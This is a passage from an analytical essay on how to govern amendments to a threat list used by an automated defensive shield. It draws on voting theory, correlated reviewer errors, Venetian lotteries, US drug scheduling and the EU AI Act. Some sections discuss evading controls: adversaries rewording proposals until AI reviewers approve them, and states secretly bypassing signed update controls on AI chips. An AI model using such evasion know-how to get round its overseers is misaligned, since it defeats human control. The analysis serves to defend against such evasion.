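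These cases support a delay after the vote, but only when proposals are public. If the delegates kept their threat list secret to keep attackers from studying it, few people could examine a pending change, and problems with it would take longer to detect.

### The case for an emergency route

The best wait depends heavily on how much harm delay does. It was 21 days in the ten-day example, but it would be zero if each day's delay to a warranted change did ten times as much harm. The model also assumes that every day of delay does the same harm, which is false for anything that spreads. If cases of an engineered virus doubled every three days (an illustrative rate), they would multiply by 1.6 during a two-day wait and by 128 during a 21-day wait.

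Announcing a new entry in advance also lets anyone who already has the weapon know how long it will keep working, which gives them a reason to use it before the deadline.

At Compound, a delay also slowed a repair. Voters approved a change to the software that pays rewards, and the new code contained a small error that let people claim tokens they had not earned. According to Dotcom, the code had passed a professional review. The delay before the change took effect had not exposed the error either. Voters could not fix it quickly because the correction had to go through the same delay, and the software paid out about $147 million in tokens.

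A list that protects people from fast threats therefore needs an *emergency route*, a procedure that skips or shortens ordinary steps. But an adversary can use it too. At Beanstalk, a proposal to delete all the deposits could go through the emergency route as easily as an urgent repair. A charter could require evidence of an emergency, but an adversary might forge the evidence or cause a small outbreak.

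### Letting emergency changes only tighten the list

One proposal would limit what the emergency route can do instead of trying to define an emergency. Delegates could use it to add or widen entries, but never to delete or narrow them or to grant exemptions. An adversary who captured the route could then not use it to remove a weapon from the list.

Compound has a similar restriction. Its Pause Guardian, a group of key-holders, can switch off four functions, such as new borrowing, without a vote. It cannot switch them back on, and it cannot stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. Dotcom recommends fast routes that can only pause a system. Another blockchain project, reviewed by OpenZeppelin (2024), lets a security council freeze the system for up to 12 hours. But six of the council's twelve members can also let an upgrade skip a 30-day wait.

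Tightening a threat list is more dangerous than pausing a lending service, because users can borrow again once a pause ends, but a shield can permanently destroy a factory. A tighten-only route would be ideal for an adversary who wanted to attack a rival. One remedy is to restrict what machines may do under an emergency entry, for instance by letting them detect and isolate equipment but not destroy it. This would not work against every threat, because some replicators might escape anything short of destruction.

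It can also be hard to tell whether a change tightens the list. Suppose delegates added an emergency entry for machines that make viral proteins. The list would be longer, but the shield might stop factories from making vaccines, which often contain such proteins. An entry broad enough to cover the shield's own machines could make those machines shut each other down. A rule that allowed any new entry would permit both changes, so someone has to test a proposed entry against the equipment people need for defence, even if the test takes only an hour.

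Mistakes would last too long if every correction had to use the ordinary route. Compound's Pause Guardian cannot undo its own pause, so a mistaken pause can last for at least the week that a vote takes. A threat list could let the emergency delegates withdraw their own additions quickly, as long as this only restored the list the ordinary procedure had approved. An adversary could abuse this to remove a warranted emergency entry, but the shield would be no weaker than before the emergency. Emergency entries could also expire after a fixed time unless the full assembly confirmed them.

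## Choosing reviewers who do not fail together

A waiting period gives reviewers time to examine a change, but they still have to judge it correctly. Adding reviewers catches more mistakes only if the new ones don't make the same mistakes. If all nine reviewers trust the same laboratory, an adversary can fool the whole panel by forging one report from that laboratory.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

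The classic argument for large panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he proved the first of what philosophers now call jury theorems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. It rests on these assumptions:

- The group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct.
- Each member is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half.
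- The members' judgements are independent, so one member's mistake makes nobody else's more likely.

Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. For nine reviewers the chance is

$$\sum_{j=5}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{9-j}.$$

If each reviewer is right with probability 0.7 (an illustrative figure), a majority vote among three is right with probability 0.78, among nine with probability 0.90, and among 25 with probability 0.98. If each reviewer is right less than half the time, adding reviewers makes the majority less reliable. For example, if an adversary's proposal is so misleading that each reviewer has only a 0.4 chance of judging it correctly, a panel of nine gets it right with probability 0.27, so a single reviewer would be safer.

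Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that it is in fundamental tension with competence. One likely reason is that experts become competent by studying the same data and textbooks, and so pick up the same errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises.

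A short calculation shows how much correlation costs. Suppose n reviewers each score a proposal, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average score then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Averaging m independent reviewers would give σ²/m, so the panel carries as much information as

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6. Ninety count as only 3.2, and no number of them can count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the correlation falls to 0.1, the original nine count as 5, so making them more independent achieves more than recruiting any number of similar colleagues.

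This formula is only a rough guide to majority votes, which also depend on how the mistakes coincide. Suppose that nine reviewers all copy one source on three proposals in ten and judge the rest independently, and that the source and each reviewer are right with probability 0.7. The correlation between any two reviewers' mistakes is 0.3, and the majority is right with probability 0.84, about as often as with five independent reviewers. Even with thousands of reviewers, that probability could not rise above 0.91. An adversary who controls the source can also make sure that its errors fall on the proposals that matter.

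### Which differences stop which attacks

Reviewers can differ in several ways, and each difference hinders a particular kind of attack.

| Reviewers differ in | Attack this hinders |
|---|---|
| Employer | An employer orders its staff to approve a change, or threatens to dismiss them |
| Country | A government coerces its own citizens |
| Discipline | A misleading proposal exploits something that one field tends to overlook |
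| Funding | A donor threatens to withdraw research money |
| Information source | Somebody forges a report or contaminates a sample |
| Software | Somebody tampers with a program that analyses or displays the change |

Reviewers who differ in one respect can still share a weakness in another. Nine reviewers from nine countries are hard for any one government to coerce, but if they all use the same program to compare versions of the threat list, anyone who tampers with that program can deceive all nine. Attackers deceived Bybit's signers in this way, through a shared screen.

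How these differences overlap also matters. Suppose nine reviewers come from three countries and rely on three laboratories, with three reviewers per country and three per laboratory. If reviewers from the same country all use the same laboratory, an adversary who coerces one country's reviewers and deceives the laboratory used by another's controls six votes. If each country's reviewers use three different laboratories, coercing one country's reviewers and deceiving one laboratory yields only five votes, because one reviewer is affected by both. If the change requires six votes, the second arrangement would stop it without adding reviewers.

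### Twenty-seven programs for missile defence

The best-known test of whether separate people make separate mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, engineers have several teams write the same program independently, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported an experiment on a problem close to a shield's. The program had to determine whether radar reflections came from a threat and, if so, signal for an interceptor.

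Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and counted a failure whenever a version disagreed with a thoroughly tested reference program.

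The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that the average version failed 702 times in a million, while at least two versions in a randomly picked group of three would have failed together about 37 times in a million. That is a large improvement, but the rate would have been about one in a million if the versions had failed independently. Since no more than eight versions ever failed together, a vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

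Some of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of all faults affected two or more versions, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined each appeared in versions from both universities. The students worked on opposite sides of the country but still found the same parts of the problem difficult.

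The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and they complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The experiment probably understates the danger for a threat list, because its test cases were random, whereas an adversary who found one of the two cases that made eight versions fail would use it every time.

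Testing is also unlikely to prove that reviewers are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required failure rate is extremely low. The three-in-a-million chance of a forced change calculated earlier for a 7-of-9 rule has the same problem, because checking it directly would take hundreds of thousands of amendments, far more than any assembly would consider.

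### AI reviewers

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing several versions of a program, now that language models have made this much cheaper. For the same reason, the designers of a threat list might have several AI systems review each amendment, but recent studies suggest that different models would add less independence than their number implies.

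*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, which is a reason to use several suppliers. It was also higher between more accurate models, so picking the best model from each supplier may give a panel of competent reviewers that tend to make the same mistakes when they are wrong.

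*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.742 to 0.822 and averaged 0.771. By the formula above, three reviewers with that average correlation count as about 1.2, and nine count as about 1.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the average. For human forecasters, the study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, and the people did not answer the same 568 questions. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

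Surprising events cannot explain shared errors on questions with settled answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, including about 14 percent where the vote was wrong. The comparison favours the best model, because the researchers could identify it only after marking the answers. Even so, a 15-model panel that does worse than one of its members is a poor substitute for independent review.

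AI reviewers also have a weakness that people don't. An adversary with access to the same models can reword a misleading proposal in private until every model approves it, then submit it. AI systems could still search thousands of pages for inconsistencies that people would miss. It would be safer to have them raise objections for human reviewers to check than to count each model's approval as a separate vote.

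### Drawing reviewers by lot

If a fixed panel of nine decides by simple majority, an adversary needs to capture five members and knows who all nine are. A charter could instead keep a pool of 200 qualified reviewers and secretly draw nine of them for each proposal. The table shows the chance that the adversary controls at least five of the nine.

| Captured members of the pool | Chance of controlling the panel |
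|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00000005 |
| 20 | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 0.045 |
| 75 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

The adversary needs to capture 100 people for an even chance of success, 20 times as many as it would need with a fixed panel. The lottery mainly prevents targeting, because the adversary has to choose whom to capture before anyone knows who will serve.

Each new draw also gives the adversary another chance to control a panel. With 50 captured reviewers, its chance of controlling a given panel is 0.045, but if it can submit a proposal every month, its chance of controlling at least one panel within a year is 0.42. Requiring a second, separately drawn panel to confirm each change would lower the chance per proposal to about 0.002. A higher threshold is less suitable, because if seven of the nine reviewers had to approve, the same 50 people would have a 0.40 chance of holding enough seats to block a given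 change.

Choosing reviewers by lottery sacrifices some expertise. If the nine best reviewers were each right with probability 0.8 and the average member of the pool with probability 0.7, switching to a random panel would raise the chance of a wrong decision from 0.02 to 0.10, even if everyone judged independently. The charter could draw a few virologists, a few engineers and so on from separate lists, but each list would be shorter and therefore easier to capture. A lottery also doesn't protect against a forged report that all 200 members of the pool have read.

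The reviewers' names should stay secret after the draw as well, because an adversary who learns all nine again needs to bribe or threaten only five. A short review leaves less time for this, but also less time to examine the change. Whoever runs the lottery must not be able to choose the result. Whoever admits people to the pool could also fill it with allies over several years, much as governments recruited new members to the whaling commission.

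The Republic of Venice used a lottery against similar dangers when it elected its head of state, the Doge. According to Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, the procedure lasted from 1268 until the Republic ended in 1797. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out its ten rounds:

1. A lottery picked 30 members of the Great Council.
2. A second lottery reduced them to 9.
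3. The 9 elected 40 people, each of whom needed 7 approvals.
4. A lottery reduced the 40 to 12.
5. The 12 elected 25, with 9 approvals each.
6. A lottery reduced the 25 to 9.
7. The 9 elected 45, with 7 approvals each.
8. A lottery reduced the 45 to 11.
9. The 11 elected 41, with 9 approvals each.
10. The 41 elected the Doge, who needed 25 votes.

Molinari thinks Venice's election procedure was meant to stop a family or clique from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control. A family couldn't know in advance whom to bribe, and the high thresholds made it hard for a faction lucky in one lottery to fill the next group with its friends. The Venetians also shut the voters away from outsiders, so they evidently didn't trust the lottery to protect people once their names were known. Mowbray and Gollmann credit the procedure with only "some resistance to corruption of voters". Its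 five centuries of use show that a complicated lottery can last, but choosing a ruler takes little of the technical knowledge that a threat list would demand, and ten rounds would be far too slow for an urgent entry.

### When reviewers are bound by the list

The people who know most about a dangerous technology often work for the companies that make it. If they review the threat list, they bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they share an employer that has an interest in the result.

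OpenAI keeps a list of dangerous capabilities for which it tests its AI models. The first version had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for a tracked risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions from society as a whole, and that it already prohibited the use of its products for political manipulation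 and investigated misuse. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through such measures instead.

Critics interviewed for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) called this a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the decision ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that persuasion had not even become a "Research Category", OpenAI's label for risks that it studies but does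 not formally track. OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological risks to that category.

One outside safety researcher, speaking anonymously, defended the decision. He said persuasion was hard to test before release and less clear-cut than weapons or hacking, so terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it. This is a good argument about testing, but it doesn't settle whether the risk belonged on the list. A definition of severity that counts only casualties and financial losses excludes a manipulated election that causes neither. OpenAI also introduced the five criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion for failing them.

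The procedure gave outsiders little assurance that commercial interests played no part. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, which is a real check, but the board is part of the same company. A self-interested removal would have gone through the same steps as an honest one and produced much the same document, so outsiders cannot tell from theயprocess which kind this was.

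Self-review doesn't always produce lenient results. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework, a level that required stronger safeguards. At the time, OpenAI was also preparing to replace the framework, having announced a rewrite in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

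A threat list's charter could let companies and governments submit evidence about entries that affect them, but leave the vote to reviewers who don't depend on those companies or governments. It could also require separate decisions on new criteria and on the removals that follow from them, so that nobody could write a criterion to fit the entry they wanted to remove.

### The cost of a varied panel

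Reviewers from different disciplines and countries take longer to agree. They may need translations or explanations of each other's methods, and if each insists on data from a different laboratory, the panel has to wait for the slowest laboratory.

Varied reviewers may also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Suppose each of nine reviewers must reach a certain level of confidence that a threat is real before approving a new entry, and these levels follow a bell curve with an average of 60 percent. If all nine must agree, the most demanding reviewer sets the standard, which on average lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The panel then acts at about 67 percent confidence if the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, but only at about 82 percent if it is 15 points.

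Requiring unanimity therefore lets the reviewer most willing to tolerate a possible threat block additions, and lets the most cautious reviewer block deletions, which may keep an overbroad entry on the list for years. A majority vote largely avoids this. With nine reviewers, the fifth most demanding sets the standard, so one extreme reviewer hardly affects it. A written standard of proof would also help, since reviewers can agree on how much evidence an entry needs while still using different laboratories and software.

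## Different rules for adding, removing and renewing entries

Under a single threshold, adding a weapon to the threat list is as hard as deleting one, which helps an adversary who wants something left off. With n delegates, the number of votes needed to force a change and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1. A seven-of-nine rule therefore protects old entries but also lets three delegates keep out a newly invented weapon. Under a five-of-nine rule, three delegates can no longer block an addition, but five can delete any entry.

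### Five votes to add, seven to remove

A charter could instead require five votes to add an entry and seven to remove one. The table shows how many of the nine delegates an adversary would have to control.

| Rule | To block an addition | To force a removal | To force an addition | To keep a mistaken entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes for everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Seven votes for everything | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
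| Five to add, seven to remove | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Against an adversary who wants threats left off the list, the split rule makes additions as hard to block as a five-vote rule does, and removals as hard to force as a seven-vote rule does. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions about capture, the chance of blocking an addition is 0.0009, compared with 0.05 under a seven-vote rule. The chance of forcing a removal is 0.000003, compared with 0.0009 under a five-vote rule.

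The last two columns show the drawback. Five captured delegates could list a rival's harmless factories, and three could then keep them listed for good. Three honest delegates who are afraid of making a mistake would have the same effect, so mistaken entries would tend to pile up.

The earlier break-even calculation, which favoured seven votes over six only above a harm ratio of 729, can help set the two thresholds. Blocking an addition is often a worse error than forcing one, and four votes are better than five if it does more than nine times the harm. A four-vote rule would let a minority act for everyone, as the US Supreme Court does when four of its nine justices agree to hear a case. On a threat list, this rule would suit temporary entries better than permanent ones.

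The machines would also need a way to determine which rule applies. Petrie and Aarne say that their AI chips could require different approvers for different types of update, but if an update's label decided the threshold, an adversary would label a deletion as an addition. A safer test is to have each machine compare the new list with the old one. If every old entry is still there, unchanged, five signatures are enough. Otherwise, the update needs seven. If exemptions can appear only inside the entry they qualify, adding one changes an old entry and so needs seven signatures too. The official guidance on what an entry's words mean would also have to be part of the entry. The test is crude, because even correcting a spelling mistake in an old entry would take seven signatures, but delegates who wanted to tighten an old entry could add a stricter one beside it with five.

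### Entries that lapse unless renewed

An expiry date makes mistaken entries easier to remove. Suppose every entry lapses after a fixed term unless five of the nine delegates vote to renew it. The supporters of a mistaken entry then need five votes to keep it, where three used to be enough. An adversary who wants a sound entry to lapse must stop five delegates from voting for it.

Five delegates can make an entry lapse, whereas removing it by vote takes seven, so expiry weakens its protection. The seven-vote rule protects an entry only between renewals. A lower renewal threshold would restore some of that protection. If four votes can renew, an adversary needs six delegates to make a sound entry lapse, but only four to keep a mistaken one. With three votes to renew, the numbers are seven and three, the same as for a seven-vote removal. The only remaining difference is that a delegate's failure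 to vote helps preserve an entry with no end date, but makes an entry up for renewal more likely to lapse.

The length of the term also matters. The next table assumes a list of 200 entries, five votes to renew an entry, and a new 0.1 chance at each renewal that any given delegate is captured. It also assumes that mistakes are discovered at random points in the term. These figures are all illustrative.

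| Term | Renewal votes a year | Average wait for a mistaken entry to lapse | Chance that an adversary makes a given sound entry lapse within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 6 months | 0.026 |
| 5 years | 40 | 2.5 years | 0.005 |
| 10 years | 20 | 5 years | 0.003 |

Short terms remove mistaken entries sooner, but they give the adversary more chances to block renewals and honest delegates more chances to refuse them by mistake. If each delegate refuses a warranted renewal with probability 0.19, as in the earlier example that combined capture with honest mistakes, a renewal that needs five votes fails with probability 0.016. About three of the 200 entries would lapse wrongly in each round. A second vote on every entry that failed the first would reduce that number to below one, assuming that honest delegates' mistakes in the two votes are independent and captured delegates refuse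 both times. Renewal votes should therefore take place well before the end date, to leave time for a second vote.

If all 200 entries expired on the same day, anyone who could prevent a single meeting could disarm the shield, or demand a great deal not to. With five-year terms and staggered dates, three or four entries would expire each month, so a month's disruption would remove only those. Staggering helps less against an adversary who cares about one weapon, because they can see years ahead when its entry expires and bribe five delegates for that vote. If delegates could renew an entry at any time in its last year, the adversary would have to keep control of all five for the whole year.

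Renewal may also become automatic. A delegate who lets an entry lapse will be blamed if an attack follows, but hardly anyone will blame her for renewing a useless one. Delegates with 200 renewals a year may well approve them all at once without reading them. Expiry would then remove few mistaken entries, while still giving an adversary regular chances to make a sound one lapse. Fully reviewing a random sample of entries would help, as long as the delegates had time to do it properly.

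### Deadlock in the AI-chip proposal

Aarne and Petrie apply expiry to a whole set of rules at once. In their proposal, each signed update to an AI chip would last for a limited time, perhaps three months, or one month for the earliest versions so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. If an update expired before the chip's owner installed another, the chip would lock. This deadline would force everyone to adopt new restrictions. Without it, a state could wait until its rivals had installed an update and then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

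If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, every chip locks, so any approver with a veto can extract concessions by threatening to block the update. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips. If that state refused to sign, everyone else's chips would lock while its own kept running.

Their remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current rules. Choosing the fraction is difficult. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to a stricter update, then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. If an extension needs every signature, any approver can again hold the system hostage by refusing to sign. In general, when f of n signatures can extend the rules, a secret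 extension takes f approvers and hostage-taking takes n − f + 1. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can do either, and could threaten a lockdown to make demands of the third.

Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical defences against secret double signing. Chips could report which version they are running, although an owner could claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver's key could sit inside a tamper-protected processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. The second idea is more promising because it doesn't depend on finding every chip. Aarne and Petrie leave its design to further research.

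They also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development might endanger everyone and so should need every major state's consent. Whatever its merits for AI research, a veto would be a bad rule for a shield, because one captured approver could switch off the defence.

A chip could also revert to fallback rules when its update expires. Aarne and Petrie describe a strict baseline that would still allow small computations, and compare it to a bill of rights. This baseline would make deadlock less harmful, so states might be more willing to give up their vetoes. Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being excluded from advanced AI research indefinitely.

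A shield needs a different kind of fallback from a chip, because a strict baseline for a chip restricts its owner, while a minimal list for a shield leaves people undefended. If the old list stays in force, nobody can disarm the shield by blocking a renewal, but mistaken entries stay too. A compromise would let the machines keep detecting and isolating whatever an expired entry describes, but no longer destroy it. The closer the fallback is to the current list, the less an adversary gains from a deadlock, but an adversary whose weapon is too new to be on the old list would still gain from one.

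### Rules that can change in only one direction

A *ratchet* allows change in one direction only. Aarne and Petrie discuss one that would let the rules on AI chips become more permissive but never stricter. It would be easy to build, because owners who aren't forced to update will install only the updates that give them more options. It would also reassure owners that nobody could impose abusive rules on them later.

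They doubt that the ratchet would usually be wise. It forbids adding restrictions, but governments would often want to start with permissive rules and tighten them as evidence of danger appeared. It would also rule out new kinds of safeguard and let owners decline a patch for a security flaw.

A strict ratchet, which would allow updates to loosen the rules but never tighten them, could conceivably work after a disaster that convinced governments that AI was dangerous but left them unsure how dangerous. The first rules could ban all computations above a moderate size, and later updates could permit particular uses as people showed them to be safe. However, better algorithms might eventually make computations below the size limit dangerous too, and nobody could then lower the limit.

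On a threat list, a permissive-only ratchet would allow removals and forbid additions, which is what an adversary with a new weapon would want. The opposite ratchet would prevent forced removals but make every mistaken or malicious entry permanent. Requiring five votes to add an entry and seven to remove one is a mild version of this second ratchet, because expiry keeps bad entries from becoming permanent.

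### Temporary drug bans in the United States

American drug law has combined quick additions with expiry dates since the 1980s. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily put a drug on Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety," a statutory phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*. According to Drug Policy Facts, the agency must consider the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope, duration and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health.

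The DEA must also publish a notice, inform the health secretary and wait at least 30 days, under the rule reproduced by FindLaw. The ban then lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one more while it works on a permanent listing. Until 2012, the ban lasted one year and the extension six months, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile. No court can review a temporary order, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

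These bans have nearly always become permanent. The chronology in the DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025) includes 109 individually named drugs that the agency listed temporarily between 1985 and 2022. Later orders made 96 of them permanent, two listings expired in 1986, and the DEA removed one drug in 2004. The chronology shows neither a permanent listing nor a removal for the other ten. But the DEA's *Substances Temporarily Controlled Under Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act* (2015) deleted seven drugs from the temporary list because permanent controls had replaced them, and these are almost certainly seven of the ten. So at least 88 percent of the temporary bans became permanent, and probably about 94 percent.

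The DEA may have chosen its cases well. Or a temporary ban may itself make a permanent one more likely, because the agency that declared the emergency also issues the permanent order, and a banned drug has few lawful sellers to defend it. The counts don't show how much each explanation contributes. The Food and Drug Administration has traditionally analysed each drug before a permanent listing, according to Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*, so the DEA did not have sole control of the process.

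The expiry dates put pressure on officials. The DEA made ten synthetic stimulants permanent in March 2017, six days before their three-year temporary listings expired. It missed the deadline for beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, an opioid whose temporary listing expired on 29 May 1987. The permanent listing took effect on 8 January 1988, more than seven months later. A separate law against close chemical relatives of listed drugs may have covered the drug in the meantime, but a shield that acted only on its list would not have acted against it during the gap.

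Another weakness of listing drugs one at a time is that chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result. By February 2018 the DEA had temporarily listed 17 relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. It then banned the whole class for two years, which Filter calls its first class-wide ban. Congress repeatedly extended this emergency measure and made it permanent in 2025, more than seven years after it began. In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service noted that the DEA had not begun the ordinary procedure for listing the class permanently.

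An entry that covers a whole class is harder to evade but more likely to be overbroad, because it includes substances nobody has tested. The people revising the threat list would face the same choice with replicators that differ slightly from a listed design. The drug cases are good evidence that temporary entries tend to stay, but they provide no evidence about capture, because nothing suggests that drug makers controlled the people deciding.

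### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets different conditions for different kinds of change, rather than requiring different numbers of votes. One of its annexes lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or detecting cheating in exams, and systems for those uses must meet extra requirements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend this list without a new law.

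To add a use, the Commission must find that it belongs to one of the eight areas the annex covers and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission might therefore be unable to add a use of middling risk, or to remove one that is already listed. A 2026 regulation amending the Act applies a similar idea to exemptions, allowing the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where other product laws give equivalent protection.

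The requirement about areas would be dangerous on a threat list because it would let the delegates add another engineered virus, but not a kind of weapon that nobody had thought of when the categories were written.

Additions and removals under the Act go through the same procedure. The Commission's change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. Inaction therefore favours whoever drafted the change. The Commission's power to make amendments lasts five years and renews automatically for another five unless one of those bodies opposes it.

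How well strict removal conditions work depends on who judges whether a proposal meets them. An adversary who controlled the officials drafting the assessment could have them declare that a weapon no longer posed a significant risk. The EU's courts could annul such a decision, but probably not in time if someone used the weapon the following week. The Act is too recent to show how often its conditions block bad removals or good ones.

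### The burden of proof

These rules all decide who has to make a case, and therefore who benefits when nobody does.

| Decision | Who must make the case | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an entry | People who think something is dangerous | Anyone planning to use it |
| Removing an entry | People who think the entry is mistaken | Competitors of those whose work it suppresses |
| Renewing an entry | People who think the danger remains | Anyone planning to use the listed weapon, and people whose harmless work the entry suppresses |

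How strong the case must be depends on the harm from each error. Let M be the harm from leaving a real threat off the list, and H the harm from suppressing something safe. Listing does less expected harm than not listing when the probability of a real threat is above

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H + M}.$$

If M is 99 times H (an illustrative ratio), delegates should list anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being a real threat. Honest delegates with perfect judgement would use the same cut-off to add, remove or renew an entry, because neither harm depends on whether the entry is already there. The case for different rules is that delegates are fallible and corruptible, and that a majority has already agreed to list any existing entry, which is some evidence in its favour. That evidence weakens as technology changes, so it makes sense to shift the burden of proof back when the entry comes up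 for renewal.

A 1 percent standard is also easy to meet with forged evidence, so an adversary could use it to get a rival's factories listed. The charter could accept weak evidence for a temporary entry, under which machines may only detect and isolate equipment. It could require much stronger evidence before the machines may destroy anything.

Renewal needs a different kind of evidence. If an entry works, nobody will use the weapon successfully during the entry's term, and an adversary can cite ten years without a successful attack as proof that the entry is obsolete. The delegates should instead ask whether someone could still build the weapon and whether any other entry would stop it. They can test both in a sealed laboratory.

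## Changing the amendment rule itself

A charter sets the voting thresholds, waiting periods and separate rules for adding and removing entries, but the charter can itself be amended. An adversary who lacks the votes to delete a weapon from the threat list may have enough to lower the number of votes a deletion requires.

### The two-step attack

Suppose a deletion takes seven of nine votes, but any five delegates can amend the charter. An adversary who controls five delegates can have them lower the deletion threshold to five, then delete the entry at the next meeting. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, the chance that an adversary can do this is 0.0009, the same as if the deletion threshold were already five. If the adversary needed seven delegates, the chance would be 0.000003.

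More generally, suppose it takes k votes to delete an entry, r votes to change k, and q votes to change r. An adversary who gets no help from honest delegates needs to capture only

$$\min(k, r, q)$$

of them. Replacing the members can work as well as lowering the threshold. If five delegates can dismiss a colleague and choose her successor, they can replace the other four one at a time and end up with all nine votes.

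Until 2000, school bond and tax measures in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a proposition to change that requirement needed only a simple majority. Proposition 39, which involved no adversary, lowered the requirement to 55 percent and passed with 53.4 percent, less than either threshold. Similarly, one government can block a listing under the Rotterdam Convention, but three quarters can amend the treaty. An attempt to amend it this way in 2023 fell short.

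### Can a rule authorise its own change?

The philosopher Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, examines an older puzzle about amendment rules. Suppose a charter makes seven votes the only way to amend it, and seven delegates vote to replace that rule with a five-vote rule. Alf Ross, a Danish logician and jurist, treated such a change as a deduction:

1. An amendment is valid only if seven delegates approve it.
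2. Seven delegates have approved a five-vote rule.
3. Therefore, an amendment is valid if five delegates approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, so the deduction fails. If legal change has to be a valid deduction, no amendment rule can authorise its own replacement.

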